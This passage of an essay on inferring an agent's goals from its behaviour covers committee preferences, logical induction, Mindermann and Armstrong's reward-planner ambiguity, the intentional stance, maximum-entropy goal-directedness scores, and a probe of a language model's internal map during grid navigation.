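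Kosoy acknowledges that an agent with little time to think could behave in any way, given suitable starting probabilities, and that inferring those probabilities and the utility function together might fit both to accidents in the data. She hopes the right mathematics will strike a balance, because people seem able to attribute values to one another without ever seeing anyone deliberate for very long. Another participant in the discussion doubted that anyone could tell whether the balance was right. We can check a model's prediction of what a person will do next by waiting, but we have no comparable way to discover that it has found the wrong values.

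What an agent would value after enough thought can also differ from what it is acting for now. Kosoy imagines aliens who hold red cubes sacred and argue about whether blue cubes are sacred too. If they would eventually decide that blue cubes are sacred, she would say they already value blue cubes. That may be the right way to describe their values, but an alien who hasn't made up his mind and walks past a blue cube in danger isn't acting to protect it.

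### The committee objection

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked Kosoy what preferences her method would attribute to a committee. To him, the right answer seemed to be some kind of bargain between the members, and he didn't see how looking for the preferences that the committee satisfies most effectively would find it.

Kosoy replied that if the members cooperate well, they will choose a policy that nobody could improve for one member without making it worse for another. Such a committee acts as if it were maximising a weighted sum of its members' utilities,

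c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + cₙuₙ,

where the weights are never negative and add up to 1. The more complicated the committee's choices are, the fewer utility functions fit them, and the closer the observer can get to this sum.

Christiano answered that hardly any real committee has reached an efficient compromise, and that assuming otherwise sidesteps the difficulty. An old voting puzzle shows what can happen without such a compromise. Three councillors have to choose between a library, a pool and a park.

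| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alia | Library | Pool | Park |
| Bo | Pool | Park | Library |
| Cal | Park | Library | Pool |

A council's three members vote on a library, a pool and a park, two at a time. Alia and Cal prefer the library to the pool, Alia and Bo prefer the pool to the park, and Bo and Cal prefer the park to the library. The council therefore has no single ranking of the three, and no utility function fits all its votes. But every councillor may have thought the matter through perfectly, so it would be wrong to explain the votes by saying that the council hadn't worked something out.

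Kosoy sees no difference in principle between an imperfect committee and an imperfect person, and thinks the observer should rely on what either would do after long deliberation. But the council's choice may depend on how it deliberates. If it votes first between the library and the pool, and then between the winner and the park, it builds the park. If it starts with the pool and the park, it builds the library.

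Christiano thinks people may be less unified than Kosoy supposes. A person may consist of interacting processes with different goals, and the goals a person settles on after reflection may depend on how they reflect. If so, a method that treats every inconsistency as unfinished reasoning would attribute to people goals they don't have.

### Logical induction

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before proving them. It works like a betting market. A contract on a statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true, and the contract's price is the probability the market gives the statement. If the market is a logical inductor, no trader whose strategy is quick enough to compute can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

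Under this condition, the prices eventually settle down, and in the limit they satisfy the ordinary laws of probability. They also come to reflect patterns before anyone has proved them, since a trader could otherwise profit by betting on them. A market like this could price "4,294,967,297 is prime" at 90 cents today and at almost nothing once someone has tried dividing by 641. The theory therefore allows for Ines's 90%.

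The theory helps an observer much less with any particular choice. Changing the prices on any finite number of days leaves the guarantee intact, because a trader can make only a limited profit from those days. So for any finite series of presses Ines makes, some logical inductor has prices that would make those presses the best way to win the money, and another has prices that would make them the best way to avoid it. Logical induction can rule out only mistakes that follow an easily computed pattern and go on forever, and an observer sees only a finite number of choices.

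### Models of limited planners

Psychologists have studied how ordinary people infer goals. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe describe an observer who has a model of how agents act. The model gives the probability of each action if the agent had a given goal, assuming that agents tend to act rationally within the constraints of their environment. After seeing an action, the observer uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each goal is. In a simple world of moving figures, this lets the observer infer a figure's goal and predict what it will do when the constraints change.

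Because the agents only *tend* to act rationally, one odd move needn't rule out a goal. But random slips are a poor model of what an agent hasn't worked out. Suppose Ines plays five rounds with her number and learns her winnings only at the end. She presses the left button every time. An observer assumes that she knows her arithmetic and presses the wrong button by accident in one round out of ten. Five left presses are then 9⁵, or about 59,000, times as likely if she is avoiding the prize as if she wants it. If she does want the prize and is making the same honest mistake each round, every repetition makes the observer more confident of the wrong goal.

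It is better to model the limit itself. Suppose the observer suspects that Ines checks whether a number has a small factor and, if she finds none, assumes it is prime. He can test this with three numbers of nearly the same size. Two of them are 4,294,967,291, which is prime, and 4,294,967,295, which is obviously composite because it ends in 5. The table shows which button different agents would press when the left button pays for a prime.

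| Agent | …291 (prime) | …295 (divisible by 5) | …297 (divisible by 641) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the prize, knows all arithmetic | Left | Right | Right |
| Wants the prize, checks only small factors | Left | Right | Left |
| Shuns the prize, knows all arithmetic | Right | Left | Left |
| Shuns the prize, checks only small factors | Right | Left | Right |
| Always presses the left button | Left | Left | Left |

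All five rows are different, so if the agent is one of these five, three presses are enough to identify both its goal and how far it has worked things out. The hypothesis about Ines could also have turned out wrong. If she had pressed the left button for the number ending in 5, the observer could not have explained the press by saying that the factor was too hard to find.

He could still rescue the hypothesis by supposing that Ines thinks numbers ending in 5 are prime. But if he can assume any limit that fits her behaviour, he can again give her any goal. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer cannot determine what an agent wants by watching it unless the observer already knows something about how rational it is. He can learn about Ines's arithmetic separately, for instance by asking her to sort other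 numbers into primes and composites when no prize is at stake. This assumes that she tries to sort them correctly, which is itself a claim about her goals, though usually a safe one.

### Doing the working for the agent

Often the simplest approach is to tell the agent the conclusion it hasn't reached, as Tversky and Kahneman did when they added up the gambles for people. The experimenter can show Ines that 641 times 6,700,417 is 4,294,967,297 and let her choose again. If she switches to the right button, that is good evidence that she wanted the prize. The observer only has to assume that she can follow a multiplication.

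She might move only because she thinks the experimenter is dropping a hint. The experimenter could check for this by showing her the factors of some other number, which give her no reason to move. Contestants in the Monty Hall problem may find an explanation less convincing than a version with a hundred doors, in which the host opens 98. If a contestant swaps when there are a hundred doors but not when there are three, it is hard to argue that she doesn't want the car.

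This works best when the missing step is short and the agent can check it. An agent that has to think for weeks may have different goals by the time it finishes, so its new choice is weaker evidence of its earlier goals.

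## Compare rival goals that fit the same behaviour

A mouse sits in the middle of a corridor. Cheese appears at the left or right end, and the mouse always walks to it. At least three explanations predict exactly the same walks. The mouse may want cheese, which is what almost anyone would say. It may hate cheese but be very bad at avoiding it. Or it may not care about cheese and turn towards the smell out of habit.

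Mindermann and Armstrong argued in 2018 that this problem is general and that watching the agent for longer doesn't solve it. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives each action in each situation a number, higher for actions the agent wants more. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and includes all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts from it.

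### Three planners for one mouse

Let the reward function R be 1 for walking to the cheese and 0 for walking away. Then −R gives −1 for walking to the cheese and 0 for walking away.

| Planner | Reward for walking to the cheese | Reward for walking away | What the mouse does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Walks to the cheese |
| Perverse: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Walks to the cheese |
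| Indifferent: turns towards the smell, whatever the rewards | Any number | Any number | Walks to the cheese |

The indifferent planner ignores the reward function, so it produces the same behaviour whatever the reward function is. Unless the observer assumes something about the planner, the mouse could therefore want anything.

The experiments in earlier sections help with part of this problem. If the experimenter crosses the corridors, so that setting off to the left leads to the right-hand end, a mouse that only turns towards the smell will miss the cheese. But Mindermann and Armstrong suppose that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, including that one. A more complicated habit would still fit, such as turning towards the smell in ordinary corridors and away from it in crossed ones. The perverse planner also adjusts to crossed corridors just as the perfect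 one does, because it has to keep track of which way leads to the cheese to find the worst way of avoiding it.

The ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to help the agent. Mindermann and Armstrong apply an earlier theorem to a helper who doesn't know the reward function. Whatever the helper does, the result under some reward function will fall short of the best by at least half the largest possible shortfall. The helper can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the agent's behaviour.

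### Why simplicity does not settle it

One could object that an observer should prefer the simplest explanation, and that a cheese-hating mouse with a perverse planner is needlessly complicated. Mindermann and Armstrong tested this objection using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something.

A programmer can turn the sensible explanation of the mouse into the perverse one by adding just two minus signs, one to the reward and one to the planner, which makes the program hardly any longer. Adding two more turns it back, so neither explanation can be much simpler than the other.

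The indifferent planner can also be described by a short program. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour can be run to produce it, so a programmer can take the shortest program for such a pair and add an instruction to produce the same behaviour whatever the reward. The result is only slightly longer than the shortest explanation of any kind. The same method gives a planner rewarded only for doing what it does anyway, which the second-order test already excludes.

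Mindermann and Armstrong think the sensible explanation of human behaviour is more complicated than these empty ones. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A planner that described this bias would have to include its size for each product. It would also have to separate bias from taste, and people disagree about that. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently in another study, and some people changed their minds about which of two choices was rational after hearing an argument. So a sensible explanation seems to need information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

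That last step is a conjecture, since nobody has an exact definition of "sensible". The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation was a single character long. Mindermann and Armstrong exclude such languages by requiring that simple operations, like adding a minus sign, have short programs. This seems fair, because someone would have to know the sensible explanation already to invent such a language.

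### What people assume about one another

People often agree when they judge each other's goals. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable way of pursuing it. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that nobody could learn them from observation alone.

We can plausibly assume that agents usually do better than chance at getting what they want. This assumption rules out the perverse planner. The second-order test already relies on it, since under that test cheese is a goal only if the mouse's adjustments bring it more cheese.

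The assumption isn't enough for harder cases. Ines, the quiz contestant who thought 4,294,967,297 was prime, moved to the wrong button every time the buttons swapped. An observer needs a more detailed idea of how she reasons. Some researchers model particular biases, such as caring too much about the near future, and infer their strength along with the reward function. Others suggest treating human mistakes as good solutions to the problems our ancestors faced. Mindermann and Armstrong object that this would require people to have roughly the same goals as evolution, which they don't.

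Observers agree because they share assumptions, but they could all be wrong in the same way. Their assumptions are also likely to work best on agents that resemble them, and may be a poor guide to insects or computer programs.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett instead argues that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this is useful for predicting what it does. An observer can take the *physical stance* towards a system and predict its behaviour from what it is made of. Or she can take the *intentional stance*, treating the system as a rational agent and predicting that it will do whatever its beliefs and goals make sensible. The player of *Civilization IV* who expected the computer to attack his undefended city was taking the intentional stance.

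Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg proposed a formal version in *Agents and Devices* (2018). As *Measuring Goal-Directedness* describes it, the observer uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely a system is to be an agent with a goal rather than "just a device". The method gives simpler utility functions a higher starting probability. It assumes that an agent usually takes the best action but sometimes acts at random.

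Suppose, in a simplified example, that the mouse walks to the cheese in ten trials out of ten. An agent that wants cheese, but picks an end at random one time in ten, would walk to the cheese 95% of the time, so the probability of ten walks in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. For a device that always picks an end at random, the probability is 1 in 1,024, so the evidence favours the agent by about 600 to 1. But a device that always turns towards the smell would reach the cheese every time, which fits the results even better. The conclusion therefore depends on which devices the observer considers and how likely she thought they were beforehand.

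*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) shows how little it takes for a system to look like an agent. An observer supposes that the system believes it is in some environment, which needn't resemble the real one, and chooses an event that counts as success. She may attribute that goal to the system if its behaviour would give it the best possible chance of success in the supposed environment.

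McGregor and colleagues proved that every system can be interpreted as behaving in the best way to achieve some goal. If its behaviour involves no randomness, there is even an imaginary environment in which any other behaviour would do worse. The observer can suppose that the system believes it will lose all hope of success if it ever acts differently. Even a stone rolling downhill can be interpreted this way, as believing that rolling is its only chance of success. So an observer can't recognise agents by checking whether their behaviour is the best way of achieving some goal, and McGregor and colleagues present this as a challenge for the approach in *Agents and Devices*.

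In their framework, a change in the supposed goal can also be balanced by a change in the supposed beliefs. Suppose a woman wants to warn her brother, and is 90% sure he is at his house and not on his boat. Yesterday she left a note at the house. Today she leaves one at the boat, because if he is at the house he has already had the warning. An observer who thought she wanted him to find as many notes as possible would have to conclude that she thinks he is on the boat.

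McGregor and colleagues don't say which of the permitted interpretations is best. They suspect the answer involves limits on an agent's memory and thinking. That is plausible, since explaining a stone's rolling by a goal would require attributing a strange and detailed belief to the stone, but they haven't used the idea to rank interpretations.

### The wasp in the sugar trap

Ranking goals by how well they predict behaviour can favour the wrong goal when an agent fails at what it is trying to do. The web essay *Goal-directedness* gives the example of a wasp that flies into a trap baited with sugar water and never gets out. The goal of collecting sugar for its nest explains why the wasp flew in, but also predicts that it will fly home again. The goal of being trapped fits better, because it predicts that the wasp will fly in and stay there. By the same reasoning, a weak chess player who loses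 most games would seem to be trying to lose.

The essay solves this with two models of the world. In the observer's model, wasps almost never escape from the trap. The observer attributes the same model to the wasp, except that escaping is easy. A wasp with that model and the goal of taking food home will fly in and fail to get out, as real wasps do. The essay counts the difference between the two models as extra complexity, so that an observer can't add false beliefs freely.

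Even so, an observer can choose which part of the explanation to complicate. The essay imagines a chess program that treats its two knights as different kinds of piece, and so fails to recognise a winning position when the "wrong" knight is on the board. We could say that its goal is to win at chess but it misunderstands knights, or that it is playing a slightly different game well. The essay conjectures that an observer could explain any behaviour perfectly by complicating only the goal, the agent's model of the world, its knowledge or its reasoning.

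An experiment could help identify the wasp's goal by offering it an empty trap and a saucer of sugar water in the open. The wasp should choose the trap if it wants to be trapped and the saucer if it wants sugar. If it wants sugar, it should also leave a trap when someone makes the exit easy to find. Watching more wasps die in ordinary traps would never separate these goals, because those traps always combine sugar with captivity.

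### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a score called *maximum-entropy goal-directedness*. The score measures how much better an observer can predict an agent's behaviour by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. It also allows for agents that pursue their goals badly.

1. Choose a utility function U for the goal.
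2. For each level of success that an agent could have at this goal, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. "Most random" means having the highest entropy, a measure of unpredictability. This avoids assuming anything about the agent except how well it does.
3. Out of all these behaviours, take the one that best predicts what the agent actually does.
4. Subtract the accuracy of random guessing.

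For a single choice, the behaviours in step 2 give each action *a* the probability

P(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU(b)),

where the sum covers every available action *b*. The number β represents competence. An agent with β = 0 acts at random, and an agent with a very large β almost always takes the best action. If there are *n* actions, the score is

the average of ln P(action taken) − ln(1/n),

using whichever β makes it highest.

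The mouse has two actions, so random guessing gives each a log probability of ln(1/2), or about −0.69. If the mouse always walks to the cheese, the best prediction gives that action a probability of 1. Since ln 1 = 0, the score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, which is ln 2. If the mouse walks to the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that action a probability of 0.8. The average log probability is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50, so the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

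| How often the mouse walks to the cheese | Score for wanting cheese |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always walks away from the cheese scores as high as one that always walks to it, because β can be negative. U and −U therefore always get the same score, which is the problem of the perverse planner again. The paper mentions that one could make the score negative for agents that do worse than chance. That would solve the problem by assuming that agents usually do better than chance at getting what they want.

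The score measures how much evidence there is for a goal, not how strongly the agent wants it. An agent that makes more choices can score higher because it has more chances to show its goal. With ten two-way choices, it can score up to 6.9. A goal that is easy to achieve gives a lower score, because many other ways of behaving would also achieve it.

The best-scoring goal can also be the wrong one. Researchers calculated the best behaviour for an agent that had to reach a target area in a small grid world while avoiding a cliff. The agent scored 37.8 for its true goal when the target was one square, but 18.9 when it was four squares. They then searched for the highest-scoring utility function in the four-square case and found one that scored about 35. The agent always headed for the nearest target squares, so it looked as if it wanted only those.

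Means and final goals are hard to separate with this method too. Nadia's chores at the hostel affect her supper only through the money she earns. The researchers prove that in such cases the earlier variable scores at least as high as the later one, so Nadia would seem to want money at least as much as supper. The score also depends on what the observer measures. An agent may score low because the observer left out the thing it was pursuing, and any agent that never acts at random gets the highest possible score for its own actions.

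### What second-order dependence adds

A score calculated in one set of circumstances measures only how well a goal predicts behaviour in those circumstances. For example, when the doors work normally, the food-seeker and the sign-follower both always open the better door for food, so both score 0.69 for wanting food.

When each door delivers what is behind the other, the food-seeker changes doors and still scores 0.69. The sign-follower now opens the worse door every time but also scores 0.69, because always choosing the worse door earns the same score as always choosing the better one. Their scores differ only if the observer combines the two arrangements, with half the trials from each, and uses a single value of β for both.

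| Agent | Doors work normally | Each door delivers what is behind the other | Both arrangements together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-seeker | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Sign-follower | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

The sign-follower opens the better door in half the trials and the worse door in the rest, so no value of β predicts him better than random guessing. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* suggests applying the score to changed circumstances of this kind, as *Discovering Agents* does in its own procedure, but leaves the details for future work.

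Second-order dependence can therefore separate a goal from anything that merely accompanied it in the behaviour the observer saw. It can't exclude the perverse planner, which makes the same choices under every outcome rule, and it can't strictly exclude an indifferent planner with a habit for every possible arrangement. But the easiest way to write a short program for such a habit would be to work out which action gets the most cheese in each arrangement, then take that action. The program would contain everything needed to pursue cheese, and the observer would be calling it a habit only because she had set the reward to zero.

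### Objections to measuring goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think scores like the one for the mouse measure how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

One of the paper's examples is a mouse looking for cheese where there is none. Nothing the mouse does affects its chance of getting cheese, so it scores 0 whether it searches carefully or wanders about. This is a fair objection to a score based on the real surroundings. But the observer can instead base the score on the surroundings the mouse believes it is in, as with the cat at the empty mousehole.

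Rajcic and Søgaard also ask what exactly the mouse's goal is. It might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, to eat now or keep for later. An experimenter can settle some of these questions by switching the cheese or delaying the meal. Others may have no answer. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether getting the legal rights to some cheese would achieve the goal of obtaining cheese, and nothing about a mouse could settle that. This shows that goals can be vague, but not that they exist only in the observer's description. A man may want a quiet holiday, for example, without having any view on whether a village with one noisy café would do.

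The calculation gets much harder with two mice, because each mouse's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, but they accept that failing to measure something doesn't show it isn't there.

Rajcic and Søgaard are also pessimistic about identifying goals by looking inside the system. Two agents can pursue the same goal using completely different mechanisms. An agent may also lack a full representation of its goal, like a mouse that finds cheese by searching for something yellow. To illustrate the difficulty, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's internal settings which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. But the networks only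 sorted points into two classes, and their outputs didn't affect any later outcome. It is doubtful that the networks had goals, so the experiment is weak evidence about agents that do.

### Looking inside the agent

A year later, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a more detailed attempt to look inside an agent. They agree with Rajcic and Søgaard that behaviour alone is not enough. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, as it moved one step at a time across a map made of text towards a goal square.

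The researchers began with the model's behaviour. Rotating or reflecting the map made no significant difference to how well the model did, so it wasn't relying on the map's layout. When a key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model always collected it. After the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. It isn't clear whether the model was acting to get the key or was merely drawn off course. An experimenter could find out by making the key collectable only from some other square and seeing whether the model went there instead.

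The researchers then trained a small network to read the model's internal activity and reconstruct its picture of the map. The network identified about 70% of the squares correctly. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were the best available on the reconstructed map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real map, 57.9% were correct on the reconstructed one. Many of the model's mistakes may therefore have come from a false picture of the map rather than from failing to pursue the goal. An observer of Ines would want to make the same distinction.

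It is still uncertain whether the reconstructed map guides the model's moves. About 87% of the moves fitted the real map, slightly more than fitted the reconstructed one, so the reconstruction must leave out some of what the model uses. Any wrong map will also make some mistakes look correct by chance. And when Arghal and colleagues altered the model's internal activity to move the goal or the agent, its choices changed only if they altered every layer of the network at once.

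Evidence of this kind can answer part of Mindermann and Armstrong's argument. The lookup table and the searching player in noughts and crosses work differently inside, even when they play alike, so an observer who can inspect the machine's insides may be able to rule out the indifferent planner. The perverse planner is harder to rule out. Suppose the observer finds a number inside the mouse that rises as the mouse gets closer to the cheese, and the mouse always takes the step that raises this number most. She could call the number a reward and the mouse a good planner, or call it a penalty and the mouse a perverse one, because the mechanism fits both descriptions.

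### Facts about the agent or a way of describing it

Realists about goals think an agent has its goals whether or not anyone finds it useful to describe it that way. Davidson's view that reasons are causes is naturally read as realist. Interpretationists think that to have a goal is to be the kind of system that the intentional stance predicts well. McGregor and colleagues treat the stance as an optional perspective, and count it as a strength of their framework that one system can have several correct interpretations.

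An interpretationist can reply that a mouse that hates cheese and plans perversely might be the same mouse as one that wants cheese and plans well, described with the signs of both its goal and its planning reversed. Similarly, Anders Celsius's original temperature scale had water boiling at 0 and freezing at 100, the reverse of the modern scale, but both scales describe the same temperatures.

Only part of describing a goal is up to the observer, who chooses which variables to include, how much detail to use, and what counts as a mistake. Whether the mouse would change direction in a crossed corridor is a fact about the mouse, even if nobody ever builds the corridor. That fact rules out some descriptions of its goal, and interpretationists have to accept this as much as realists do.

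The last of these choices is the hardest to treat as only a difference in notation, because people sometimes do act against what they want. Suppose a woman lights a cigarette every evening but has also paid for a course to help her stop smoking. She might want to smoke and have paid for the course by mistake, or she might want to stop and be making a mistake each time she lights a cigarette. Both descriptions could fit everything she does, but a friend who has a packet of cigarettes and wants to help would offer her one under the first description and not under the second. If the friend asks her and she says that she wants to stop, relying on her answer requires assuming that what she says is a better guide to her goals than what she does each evening. This is a normative assumption of the kind Mindermann and Armstrong describe.
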